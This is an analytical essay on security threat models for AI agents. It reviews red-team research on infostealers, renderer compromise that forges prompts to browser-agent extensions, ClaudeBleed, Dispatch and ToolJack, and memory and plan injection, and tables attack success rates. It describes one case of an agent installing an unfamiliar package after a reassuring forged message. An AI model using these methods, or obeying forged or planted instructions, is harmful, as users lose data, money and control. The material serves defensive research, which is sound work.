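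Symantec takes Aoki's development as a sign that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. The target list alone is weak evidence for this, because adding an agent to it can take so little work that criminals might do it for data they only hope to sell. Rubín explains that many infostealers receive their collection rules remotely, so an operator can target another agent by adding a folder to a list, without rebuilding the malware. Okta's observations of the market are more convincing, because it found a vendor that specialised in AI session tokens and software that lets buyers pick those tokens out of a large set of logs.

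Thieves don't always need the user's device to steal AI credentials. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and links the attacks to large-scale theft of AI usage. A stolen credential is therefore not proof that the user's laptop is infected. These incidents also strengthen the case for limiting what a credential is worth, since a spending cap works the same way wherever the key leaked from.

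### The missing infection rate

None of these data show how likely an agent user is to have an infected device. Okta counted credentials on machines already known to be infected. Wiz's percentages describe a set of stolen secrets, and Anthropic emailed people whose accounts a thief had used.

Let I mean that a computer caught an infostealer during some period, and A that its user was logged in to Claude. The rate that an evaluator wants is P(I | A), the probability of infection given a Claude login. By Bayes' theorem,

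P(I | A) = P(A | I) × P(I) / P(A)

Okta's dump gives a rough value for P(A | I), because 7% of the infected machines had an Anthropic cookie, but P(I) and P(A) are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of all computers caught an infostealer in a year. If 2% of all computers had a Claude login, the infection rate among them would be 3.5%. If 14% had one, the rate would be 0.5%. The dump is therefore compatible with Claude users being infected much more often than average or half as often.

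Even the 7% may not apply beyond this dump. Sellers chose which logs to give away, and they may have kept the most valuable ones for paying customers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* warns that the breakdown reflects this dump, not the popularity of each service.

Larger counts have the same problem. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million infected hosts and devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026 by monitoring more than thirty infostealer families and the places where criminals trade the resulting logs. The device count could be the numerator of an infection rate, but it is given without the number of computers at risk.

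Gen's figures come closest to giving a rate, because the company knows whose computers it protects. Its software detected infostealers among more than 3.3 million users over the same six months, but Rubín doesn't give the total number of protected users, so the rate can't be calculated. A detection also doesn't necessarily mean an infection, since the software may have blocked the malware before it ran. And the rate for all of Gen's customers might differ from the rate among people who use agents. Rubín narrows the group slightly by reporting that Gen detected Amatera and Remus, two infostealers that target coding agents, among tens of thousands of users over three months. Those users encountered malware that looks for agent files, but they didn't necessarily have an agent.

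Agent users' devices may well be compromised at a different rate from everyone else's. In March 2026, analysts at the security company EclecticIQ found criminals imitating the download pages of Gemini CLI and Claude Code to spread an infostealer (*SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer*, 2026). In April, Field Effect, another security company, responded to an incident in which someone had apparently tricked a developer into having a coding agent download and run Atomic Stealer. People are exposed to these attacks because they use agents. But many developers use agents on company laptops with better protection than a home computer. Nobody has published data showing which effect is larger.

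Anthropic could publish the share of active Claude accounts on which it detected a stolen session. That would measure hijacking and probably understate the infection rate, because thieves don't use every session they steal. An employer that manages its own laptops could get better data by comparing infections on machines with and without an agent.

Without a known theft rate, the case for assuming theft is strong for protections that burden users little but unproven for those that burden them heavily. Suppose the expense and inconvenience of a protection together amount to k per user per year, and the protection reduces the loss from each theft by ΔL. If a fraction p of users suffers a theft each year, the protection is worthwhile when p > k/ΔL. A spending cap adds almost no expense or inconvenience, so it makes sense even if theft is rare. Requiring users to log in again every hour would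 disrupt any agent that works unattended, which is hard to justify without some estimate of p.

### Whether anything is left to protect

Someone who accepts Microsoft's first law might reply that planning for total compromise is futile, because nothing is left to defend.

The device is only one part of the system. An attacker with full control of a laptop can take what is stored there and do whatever its logins permit. The attacker can't reach accounts that the agent never had access to, spend beyond a cap that the service enforces, or keep using a stolen login after the owner has revoked it from a clean device. The service can also keep its own record of the attacker's actions, which malware on the laptop can't edit.

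How well expiry and revocation protect the user depends on whether the malware stays on the device. If an infostealer copies files and leaves, its operator loses access once the stolen credentials expire or are revoked. Malware that stays can copy the next token too. Anthropic told its customers that signing them out stopped the stolen sessions but didn't remove the malware, and Engadget adds that the next login on an infected machine gives the same attacker a new cookie. Malware on the device can also run the user's agent directly, as happened in the attack on the Nx software packages. Short credential lifetimes help little in these cases, but narrow permissions and spending caps still limit the damage as long as the attacker can't loosen them from the same device.

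If a user can remove a spending cap by clicking a button while logged in, malware acting as the user may be able to remove it too. It may also be able to approve requests in a box that the client draws on the screen. A designer who assumes the device is compromised therefore has to put each limit where the device can't change it, or require confirmation from outside the device. This will make the agent somewhat less useful, because limits that restrict a thief usually restrict the user too.

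Some evidence suggests that making credentials less valuable changes what criminals target. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* reports that passwords are losing their value to thieves as people reuse them less and more services adopt two-factor authentication and passkeys, which are phishing-resistant logins. Thieves have responded by concentrating on session tokens and cookies, which still work against better-defended accounts. If services make those less valuable too, thieves will probably turn to account recovery procedures, which Trend Micro already lists among their targets.

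## The case for assuming that one component has been taken over

Planning for a fully compromised device moves most of the protection onto the company's servers. It does little to help a developer secure the client, because the assumed attacker controls all of it. Other researchers assume that the attacker has taken over one part of the client, such as a single extension or the process that displays a web page, and ask whether the other parts remain secure. The Chromium project already designs Chrome this way to defend against hostile web pages, although it excludes infected machines from its threat model.

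### How Chrome contains a hostile page

Chrome divides its work among several processes. The browser process manages the windows, files and network connections, with roughly the same privileges as the user. Web pages run in renderer processes, which interpret a page's code and draw the result. Each renderer runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that stop it from opening the user's files or starting programs. When a renderer needs something outside its sandbox, it has to send a message to the browser process through inter-process communication (IPC).

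Renderers need these restrictions because they process whatever a website sends them. Some bugs let a malicious page corrupt the renderer's memory and run the attacker's code there, which gives the attacker control of the renderer. If that renderer also held the user's bank page, the attacker could read it. Site isolation prevents this by giving each website its own renderer.

According to Chromium, someone who controls a renderer can forge messages to more privileged parts of the browser and impersonate an extension's content script, the part of an extension that runs inside web pages. They still shouldn't be able to read another site's cookies or passwords, turn on the microphone without the user's consent, or open local files. The browser process enforces much of this by checking each message against its own record of the renderer's site. For example, if a recipe site's renderer requests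 a bank's cookies, the browser process rejects the request. Chromium treats any new way around these protections as a security bug and may pay a reward for reporting it.

Chromium can guarantee this because the check happens outside the attacker's control. A compromised renderer has far fewer privileges than the user and can't alter the browser process. Malware running as the user can often alter that process, so the browser has nowhere safe to put an equivalent check.

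Chromium applies similar reasoning to Chrome's developer tools, which have their own renderer. It doesn't try to contain that renderer. Anyone who controlled the tools could already read the inspected page's cookies and run scripts in it, so treating the tools as hostile would protect very little.

### Prompts the user never wrote

Site isolation works well in ordinary browsers. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) credits it with mitigating 94 reported bugs that let one site's scripts reach another site, while increasing memory use by 9% to 13%. But an agent has to work across sites to be useful. If the user asks for an email summarising a news article, the agent must read one site and write on another.

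The researchers examined two open-source browsers with built-in agents, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. The products varied widely in popularity. Sider had 6 million users, while Vibe had 82 stars on GitHub.

All nine products separate the agent from web pages in a similar way. In a typical extension, the user types a request into a task panel, which passes it to a background script. The background script calls the language model and directs the agent's actions. The panel and the background script run in their own process, separate from any web page. A content script reads and changes the page, so it has to run in the page's renderer, alongside the website's code.

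When the agent visits the attacker's website, the page uses a memory bug to take over its renderer. The attacker then sends the background script the kind of message that the task panel sends when the user enters a request. The background scripts didn't check where such messages came from, so they passed the attacker's text to the model as the user's own instruction. The agent opens the user's mailbox on the attacker's behalf, so the compromised renderer never accesses it directly. Security researchers call a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone else a confused deputy.

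Lee and colleagues used the same foothold to read the agent's stored data. When the attacker's renderer requests this data, the browser process checks that the renderer contains the extension's content script. The check passes because the agent is active on the page, so the browser process returns the data. Young Min Kim and Byoungyoung Lee demonstrated a similar attack on ordinary extensions in 2023, and the new paper extends it to agents' conversations and keys.

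Every product was vulnerable to at least one of the two attacks:

| What the attacker could do | Products affected, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Have the agent read pages on other sites | 8 |
| Send the agent to a chosen web address | 5 |
| Have the agent click buttons and enter text on other sites | 3 |
| Have the agent use its record of past chats | 4 |
| Read a stored API key for the model | 7 |
| Read stored conversations directly | 5 |
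| Read the user's stored name or email address | 3 |

The lower numbers mostly reflect missing features rather than better defences. WebPilot was the only product that resisted forged prompts, because it only reads and summarises pages. An attacker could do anything that a product let its user do through a prompt.

In one demonstration, the victim was logged in to a test copy of HotCRP, a site where academics submit papers. BrowserOS downloaded the victim's submission, summarised the abstract and sent the summary to the attacker's server. In another, the attacker read Nanobrowser's stored conversations and learned that the victim had been looking for job candidates. Nanobrowser then wrote a phishing email about recruitment and sent it from the victim's Gmail account.

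Ordinary prompt injection was less reliable in the same products. Instructions hidden in a web page consistently failed when the attack required several steps. The forged prompts worked for long sequences of actions, probably because the model received them as the user's request and not as part of a page.

### How likely a takeover is

Lee and colleagues cite 295 Chrome vulnerabilities published between January 2023 and December 2025 as evidence that attackers can take over a renderer. Researchers disclosed about six memory corruption bugs a month during that time. On average, at least one vulnerability every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer. Chromium's developers expect more exploitable bugs in future versions.

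These figures show that the bugs exist, but not how often criminals use them against people who run agents. Most disclosed bugs stop working once users update. Lee and colleagues tested their attacks on an older version of Chromium, using two known bugs, so their results show what can happen after a takeover but don't measure how hard the takeover is.

Their better argument is that an agent saves the attacker a step. In an ordinary browser, an attacker who controls one renderer and wants another site's data generally needs a second bug to escape the sandbox. Let r be the probability that an attacker has a working renderer exploit for the victim's browser, and e the probability that an attacker who has one also has a sandbox escape. The attacker succeeds with probability r × e without an agent, and about r with an agent that accepts forged prompts. If one in ten attackers with a renderer exploit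 also has a sandbox escape, the agent makes success about ten times as likely.

This advantage shrinks as escapes become easier to find. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) describes controlled tests in which Claude built working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, including an escape from Chrome's sandbox. These results make renderer takeover more realistic, but they also make it less safe to assume that the attacker will stay in the renderer. If e approaches 1, attackers who take over a renderer will usually also get the rest of the user's account.

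### Four repairs, one of them measured

Lee and colleagues trace the attacks to two mistakes. The products didn't verify who had sent a prompt, and they let renderers read the agent's storage without restriction. The researchers recommend four changes:

- **Check the origin of each prompt.** The background script should accept requests only from the extension's own task panel.
- **Restrict access to stored data.** Renderers should have no direct access to the agent's storage. If a content script needs something harmless, such as the user's colour theme, the background script can supply it from a short list of permitted items.
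- **Share as little as possible.** Sider let content scripts read the user's API key only to check whether a model was available, which the background script could have done instead.
- **Protect the prompt from page text.** Even a genuine request can go wrong if hidden instructions on a page override it.

The origin check works because the browser process labels each message with its true origin, and a compromised renderer can't change the label. But a check that used only the extension ID attached to a message might fail, since Chromium's documentation lists that ID as a gap in its protection.

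Storage needs similar care. HARPA AI kept its data in a kind of storage that content scripts can't open. But its developers had also built a message channel through which a content script could request the same data, and the attacker used that channel.

Lee and colleagues give example code for the origin and storage checks and explain from Chrome's design why the checks should work, but don't report testing them. They measured only the protection against page text, which they call a guardrail. BrowserOS and Nanobrowser both use a planner, which decides the next stage of a task, and a navigator, which chooses individual actions. The guardrail keeps web content away from the planner. Another language model then compares each proposed action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions, and blocks any that don't fit.

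The researchers sampled 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and added injected instructions to the pages:

| Product | Tasks completed without guardrail | Tasks completed with guardrail | Successful injections without guardrail | Successful injections with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 20% | 14% | 89% | 0% |
| Nanobrowser | 27% | 29% | 52% | 0% |

In BrowserOS, keeping web content from the planner alone stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the checking model blocked the other 15. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without page content, so all of its improvement came from the checking model.

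Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The injected instructions asked for only one action, opening a web address, and the researchers adapted them to evade the products' existing defences, not the guardrail. An attacker who knew about the guardrail might try to influence the navigator's stated reasons, which the checking model reads. Lee and colleagues describe BrowserOS's loss of six percentage points as modest, but it is 30% of the tasks it had been completing. Some of that loss could be due to chance in a sample this small.

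More importantly, the guardrail defends against the content attacker but doesn't address the forged prompts that are the paper's main finding. If an attacker has forged the user's request, the checking model will compare each action with the forged request and find that they match. Only the origin check stops that attack, so the 0% figures shouldn't count as evidence of safety against a compromised renderer.

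Lee and colleagues reported the attacks to all the vendors. At the time of writing, BrowserOS had addressed the reported problems, and the researchers were still waiting for the others to respond. After the report, BrowserOS's developers also redesigned the product, replacing the background script with a small server on the user's computer that receives prompts from the task panel. The researchers found that an attacker's web page could send forged requests to this server without any memory bug. The redesign therefore left users exposed to a much weaker attacker, who only needs the user to open a web page.

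### When the component is another extension

An attacker who persuades someone to install a malicious extension doesn't need a memory bug. Several researchers have started from a malicious extension in attacks on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser with their logins.

In April 2026 the security firm LayerX reported a flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, in how the Claude browser extension received commands from claude.ai, Anthropic's website. The extension checked that a command came from the site but not which script on the site had sent it. Another extension could insert a script there and have Claude carry out any prompt, including in the user's Gmail or GitHub account. Anthropic responded in May by restricting the site to nine fixed tasks.

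Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security firm, then found that an extension could start those nine tasks by simulating a click on claude.ai. Browsers mark clicks to distinguish a person's from a script's, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. According to The Hacker News (2026), the user has to approve the task by default before Claude reads anything, but the task runs immediately if the user has chosen to let Claude act without asking.

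Manifold reported this on 21 May through what TechRadar describes as Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic later marked that internal report as resolved. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and confirmed the flaw was still there. Anthropic had published no response by 14 July, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was still planning a repair or had accepted the remaining risk.

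Anthropic's restriction to nine tasks helped by preventing extensions from making up their own instructions. However, Manifold complained in Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) that it didn't limit who could request those tasks. Lee and colleagues had found the same mistake in other products. Manifold's proposed repair is one line of code that rejects simulated clicks. That should stop an ordinary extension, but probably not an attacker who controls the renderer, since Chromium acknowledges that it doesn't yet prevent some forged user gestures.

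Manifold also found that Claude's side panel skips its permission checks if the panel's address contains a certain value. Only the extension can currently create such an address, so an attacker would need another bug first. Anthropic closed this report as informative because the extension uses the value only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Whether this counts as a vulnerability depends on which takeovers an evaluator is willing to assume. Chromium also protects against attackers who need another bug first, but there are years of evidence that renderer bugs keep appearing, and no comparable record exists for the bug needed here. Still, the repair looks easy, which may be reason enough to make it.

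In August, Anthropic announced the extension's full release, under a slightly different name, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Claude can now take actions without individual approval if a classifier, an automated check, finds that they match the user's request. In Anthropic's tests with these safeguards, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These are strong results against the content attacker, but Anthropic doesn't discuss malicious extensions in the announcement. The classifier has the same limitation as Lee and colleagues' guardrail, because a task started by another extension would look like the user's request.

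Claude's extension isn't unusual in this respect. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes research by Forever Security on five products. In each, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page. An extension with two common permissions could insert code into that page and send its own commands. It could direct the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, read local files in Chrome and Comet, and switch on the camera and microphone in Chrome. Forever Security demonstrated these attacks but didn't observe criminals using them.

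Forever Security says all five vendors paid for the findings: Google and Perplexity $7,000 each, Microsoft $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. Google and Microsoft also fixed their flaws and published entries for them in the public vulnerability catalogue. Both companies exclude malware running as the user, but here they accepted findings that assumed the attacker had already installed an extension in the victim's browser. The extension had permission to change web pages and network traffic, but not to read files or use the camera, so the attack crossed a boundary that the browser was supposed to enforce.

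A takeover can also spread beyond the browser. *ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman of Forever Security, examines Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman found that an extension able to control claude.ai could send commands through Dispatch as if it were the user. The demonstration used four written prompts and automatic clicks on the website's approval buttons. Claude was at first reluctant to install an unfamiliar package, but installed it after a follow-up message in the user's voice offered reassurance. The package opened the Calculator app, which showed harmlessly that an attacker could run programs.

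The desktop app could be on a different computer as long as it used the same Claude account, so an extension on someone's home computer could run programs on their work laptop. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October 2026. Weizman reports that Claude Code's remote-control feature and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, because they also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

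The simulated click on claude.ai started a task, but by default a person still had to approve it in the extension's own panel. Dispatch, however, put its approval buttons on the website the attacker already controlled, so the attacker could click them.

### Where a boundary exists

The main advantage of assuming a limited takeover is that developers can usually fix the problems testers find. For example, they can add an origin check, move an approval box or stop sharing an API key with web pages. But the developer of a single application often needs help from the operating system to stop malware running as the user from copying a token.

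But the assumption makes sense only if something outside the attacker's control separates the component from the rest. Suppose an evaluator assumes that an attacker controls a tool server on a Windows laptop but not the browser. If both run as ordinary programs under the same user account, the tool server can generally run code inside the browser, and it can often edit the agent's settings or stored memory too. The browser would pass the test only because the evaluator had agreed not to try these attacks. The evaluator would in effect be assuming that the whole user account is compromised while reporting results for a much weaker attacker.

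Agents have several components of this kind, with very different barriers around them:

| Component under the attacker's control | What should remain protected | What enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer of one website | Other sites, local files, the agent's prompts and storage | The sandbox and the browser process, if the agent's developer also checks message origins |
| Browser extension | Sites and functions outside its permissions | The browser's permission system, if the agent doesn't accept the extension's commands as the user's |
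| Website that can direct a desktop agent | Programs and files on the computer | Approval outside the website, which Dispatch didn't require |
| Tool server running as the user | The browser and other applications | Often very little, unless the tool server runs in a sandbox or under a separate account |

The barrier in the last row can protect some of the agent's data and leave the rest exposed. An evaluator could reasonably test whether a hostile tool server can obtain a login protected by the macOS Keychain or Chrome's App-Bound Encryption. The result would apply to that login but not to the agent's transcripts or settings if those are stored in ordinary files.

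Lee and colleagues assume that the task panel and background script remain sound, and they leave attacks that compromise those components out of scope. They also acknowledge that malware with disk access could steal stored conversations without any of their techniques, and they recommend encrypting the conversations.

A developer who wants to use this approach for a desktop agent may therefore have to build the barrier before testing it. Running each tool server in its own sandbox, with access only to the files it needs, would put it in roughly the same position as a renderer in Chrome. Escaping from the sandbox would then be a bug that somebody could report and fix.

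## Whether an agent gives a local attacker anything new

Vendors that exclude malware running as the user from their threat models often argue that such malware could do as much harm without attacking their product. If this is true of agents, installing one doesn't make an infection any worse, and a test that assumes an infected device will mostly measure what malware can do with or without an agent.

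### Added harm

The added harm of an agent is the harm an attacker can do with the agent present, minus the harm the same attacker could do on the same device without it:

A = H(device with agent) − H(device without agent)

Here H is the harm from the worst attack available to that attacker. The vendors claim that A = 0 for anyone who can run a program as the user.

Harm with the agent and harm without it should be compared for the same attacker. In the Comet audit, an attacker who controlled only a web page obtained the user's email through the agent. That attacker would have obtained nothing without the agent, so the agent added all of the harm. Malware on the same laptop could probably have copied the mailbox cookie and read the email directly, so the agent would have added little for that attacker, even though the victim would have lost the same email.

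If a login is on the laptop only because the agent needs it, its theft counts as added harm, as when a thief uses up a Claude subscription. The theft of a mailbox cookie usually doesn't count, because the cookie would have been on the laptop without the agent.

An agent can also make an existing attack harder to notice, or easier to carry out and therefore worth trying on more people. H doesn't capture these effects because it covers only the worst attack available and leaves out how often anyone would use it.

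How much an agent adds to the harm a local attacker can do depends heavily on what else is on the device. If a developer's laptop holds the keys to a company's servers, the attacker can already do so much harm that an agent may add almost nothing. Someone who keeps little on a home laptop but uses the same agent account there and at work could lose much more because of the agent.

### ToolJack

Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes an attack on the connection between Claude Desktop and Anthropic's Chrome extension. Claude Desktop can use the extension to list the open tabs, read a page or click on something. The two programs exchange requests and results through a relay on the internet.

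The attack starts when a same-user process on the victim's computer copies the user's session token. On macOS, Preamble's researcher decrypted the token from Chrome's cookie store, and the Keychain released the decryption key without prompting the user. On Windows, the researcher read the token from the desktop app's memory. Neither method needed administrator rights. The attacker then exchanges the token for one that the relay accepts, poses as the browser extension, and takes priority over the real one.

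From then on, Claude's browser requests go to the attacker, who can return anything. In one test the victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both made up by the attacker. When Claude tried to read them, the attacker supplied false text and attributed it to well-known websites. Claude could not tell that the text was false, because the relay doesn't require proof of where a result came from. Claude wrote summaries and recommendations based on the invented pages, while the victim's real tabs stayed unchanged.

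The researcher also tried to get Claude to run commands on the computer, but failed despite dozens of attempts and 14 successive variants of the planted text. Preamble describes three stages of that work. The first version openly told Claude to list the user's tabs and send the data to an outside address. The second hid the same instructions from human readers, and the third disguised them as routine website administration. Claude identified all three as attacks, and sometimes also checked claims on the planted pages with a web search.

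These refusals are good evidence that Claude resists this kind of instruction even when the attacker controls everything it reads from the browser, but they don't prove that it always will. Even if the 14 variants had been independent tries, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 19%, and they weren't independent, because one person wrote them and each built on the last. The three examples that Preamble describes were also mainly requests to collect and send data, not to run a command.

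### What ToolJack added

Anthropic rated the report "Informative". It explained that its threat model doesn't cover attacks that begin with a same-user process able to read an application's memory, and that an attacker with this access can already do as much or more by ordinary means. Claude Desktop doesn't defend the boundary between programs that the same user is running. Preamble calls this position reasonable and consistent with industry norms, and agrees that such malware could already record keystrokes, take screenshots and read files.

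Comparing the outcomes one at a time gives a more mixed answer:

| Outcome | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and recording keystrokes on the infected computer | Possible | Nothing new |
| Running programs on the infected computer | Possible | Nothing new, and the attempts to do it through Claude failed |
| Giving the user false information | Possible while malware can alter the browser | Possible through Claude's summaries, with the browser unaltered |
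| Seeing and opening tabs on the user's other devices | Only if other software links the devices | Possible with the stolen token |

Anthropic is largely right about the infected computer. Even if the attempts to run commands had succeeded, the attacker would have gained little there, since the attack starts with the attacker's own program already running. The refusals would matter more if Claude Desktop on a second computer accepted the same false pages, because running a command there would be a real gain.

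The last row of the table describes the clearest added harm. The relay checks which user is connecting but not which device, so a token from one computer can control the Chrome extension on any device signed in to the same account. Preamble's testing tool monitored the tabs on a remote test device. The attacker could also open new blank tabs on a victim's machine without triggering a consent prompt. Anthropic's argument concerns what an attacker can do with local access, but here the attacker has local access to only one of the devices.

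The Claude Dispatch flaw, which Anthropic accepted as valid, also let an attacker on one computer reach another. That attack was more serious because it let the attacker run programs, but the second computer's owner is in much the same position in both cases. Nothing on that computer was infected, and the attacker reached it through the agent's account.

It is harder to judge whether feeding Claude false information gives an attacker anything new. Malware that can alter the browser can also change the pages the user sees. That deception is in one way stronger, because a user who checks the page finds the same false text. If only Claude's summary is false, a user who checks it against the real tabs will notice the difference. But people ask for summaries to avoid reading the pages, so many probably won't check. Preamble tested only on three devices the researcher owned, so it established what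 Claude would report but not whether anyone else would believe it.

An agent adds more to what an attacker can do with an infostealer than with malware that stays on the device, even though the infostealer is the weaker of the two. An infostealer that has copied files and left the device can no longer alter the victim's browser. But if it took a ToolJack token, the attacker could keep feeding false pages to Claude for as long as the token worked. In Preamble's demonstration, the false content came from a separate computer.

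Preamble tested only one product, and other agents may connect to the browser differently. In separate tests, the researcher also found that a stolen session could create lasting items in the victim's Claude account. Preamble suggests these items might influence Claude later if memory features are on, but didn't test this as part of ToolJack.

### Changing what the agent remembers

An agent's software sends the stored conversation back to the model with each request, so an attacker who can change it can influence the agent without intercepting anything.

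Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, call attacks of this kind context manipulation. They write the information available to an agent at time t as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

where pₜ is the user's prompt, dₜ is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge such as the system prompt, and hₜ is the stored history. The agent chooses the sequence of actions that the model considers most probable given cₜ. The result of those actions then becomes part of the next context, so a false entry in the history can affect one decision and, through it, later ones.

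Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, apply the same scheme to browser agents and add the agent's current plan, P. If δ is the text the attacker adds and ⊕ means inserting it, the possible attacks are:

| Attack | Corrupted context | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h) | Put text into the user's prompt |
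| Indirect prompt injection | (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h) | Put text on a page or in data the agent reads |
| Direct memory injection | (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ) | Write to the stored history |
| Indirect memory injection | (p, d, k, h ⊕ an earlier corrupted context) | Get the agent to store the text itself |
| Plan injection | (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ) | Write to the agent's current plan |

The first paper's case study is ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept a single history for all its users and connected services. The researchers sent an agent a Discord message containing a made-up past conversation followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a different user later asked it on X to send cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address. In a second test, the researchers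 wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent that handles transfers, which had the same effect. Both transfers took place on test networks, so nobody lost real money.

The agent adds much more harm in the Discord test than in the database test. The person on Discord had no access to the wallet or to the computer running the agent, so they could have done nothing without the agent. Someone who can write to the agent's database may have other options. ElizaOS keeps wallet keys away from the language model, but malware running as the same user could often read the keys and send the money itself. For that attacker, a false memory mainly helps disguise the theft, because it happens during a transfer the user requested.

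### How often false memories work

To measure the effect, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks. They gave four models the same malicious text in two ways, once in data the agent retrieved and once as a memory of past actions. These are the success rates for trading tasks, the largest group, with the standard system prompt and with one that warned the agent about suspicious instructions:

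| Model | Retrieved data, standard prompt | Memory, standard prompt | Retrieved data, warning | Memory, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 95% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 96% | 22% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 79% | 12% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 74% | 0.3% | 57% |

The comparison slightly favoured prompt injection, because the researchers wrapped the injected prompt in a persuasive message that used the user's name but introduced the injected memories with a neutral phrase. Memory injection still did better in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, task group and system prompt. The exception was Claude Sonnet 3.5 on basic blockchain tasks with the standard prompt, where prompt injection succeeded 90% of the time and memory injection 78%.

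The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing a threat model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost stopped following instructions in outside data but followed most of the false memories, so it would have looked nearly safe in a test that included only the content attacker.

A third system prompt told the agents to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. It reduced memory injection on trading tasks to between 36% and 54%, but partly by stopping the agents from working. GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 harmless trading tasks with that prompt, compared with 68 with the standard one.

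### Plan injection and the "3x" claim

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues tested two open-source browser agents, both running on GPT-4o. Browser-use decides one step at a time from its stored record. Agent-E starts each session without history, which protects it from false memories from earlier sessions, but its planner writes a list of steps for another component to carry out, and the researchers added steps to that list.

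The researchers let the attacker add text to the stored context, but not change the user's request, the web pages the agent saw, the system prompt or the agent's code. The paper describes this as the weakest form of context manipulation. But someone who can write to an agent's files on a laptop can usually change much more than its memory, so for same-user malware the restriction is mostly the researchers' choice. It is more realistic for someone who has broken into a cloud service that stores the agent's conversations, another route the paper mentions. That attacker may have no access to the laptop, so most of the harm they could do through the agent would be harm they couldn't do otherwise.

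The experiments compared planted instructions that were unrelated to the user's task, instructions that matched its subject, and, the most elaborate, instructions that led from the task to the attacker's goal through a series of plausible steps. For example, a recipe search could lead to a search for nearby restaurants, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address.

| Agent and attacker's goal | Unrelated | Fits the subject | Plausible steps |
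|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use, leak private data | 19% | 31% | 63% |
| Agent-E, leak private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Agent-E, give a chosen opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | not tested |
| Agent-E, give a false fact | 0% | 18.7% | not tested |

The Browser-use row comes from a different set of tasks than the Agent-E rows. On the Browser-use tasks, Agent-E leaked data 20.6% of the time when the text matched the subject and 46% when the text used plausible steps. A separate planner therefore helped, but not enough to make the agent safe.

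The paper uses "up to 3x" for two comparisons. According to the abstract, plan injection succeeds up to three times as often as comparable prompt injection. In the list of contributions, the comparison is between text with plausible steps and unrelated text. The percentages support the second version, since 63% is 3.3 times 19%. The first can't be true of undefended agents, because both kinds of attack succeeded against them more than 80% of the time, which limits the ratio to 1.25. It may be true of agents with defences, which made prompt injection much less successful but still let plan injection succeed 46% of the time on Agent-E. The paper gives the prompt-injection rates for those agents only in a chart.

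The abstract also reports a "17.7% increase" from using plausible steps to steal private data. The increase is from 35.6% to 53.3%, which is 17.7 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms.

### Newer models

All of these models are old, and research on newer ones has mostly assumed a content attacker. That research is still relevant to local attackers, because once a false memory is stored, the later stages are the same however it got there.

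*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by hiding text in documents to make an assistant store a false memory about the user. When the model managed its own memory and the false memory was meant to affect an agent's later actions, this worked 91.5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 6.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

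For the next stage, the researchers wrote false memories directly into the store, so that even a model good at rejecting them would be fully tested. This is close to what malware with write access could do. When the user later asked for something related, the system retrieved the false memory at least 94% of the time. After retrieval, the agent acted on it in 60% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in up to 89% with the other models. On unrelated tasks, the figure was between 6% and 17%.

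Claude's main protection in these tests was refusing to store the false memory, but an attacker who can edit its memory directly can bypass that refusal. Claude was also the least likely of the six to act on a false memory in related agent tasks, but it still did so more than half the time.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found similar rates across several agents. The agents stored the planted text 98% of the time on average and acted on it about 60% of the time. Two of them stored it less reliably because they rewrite information before saving it. An attacker who writes directly to the memory store could avoid that step as well.

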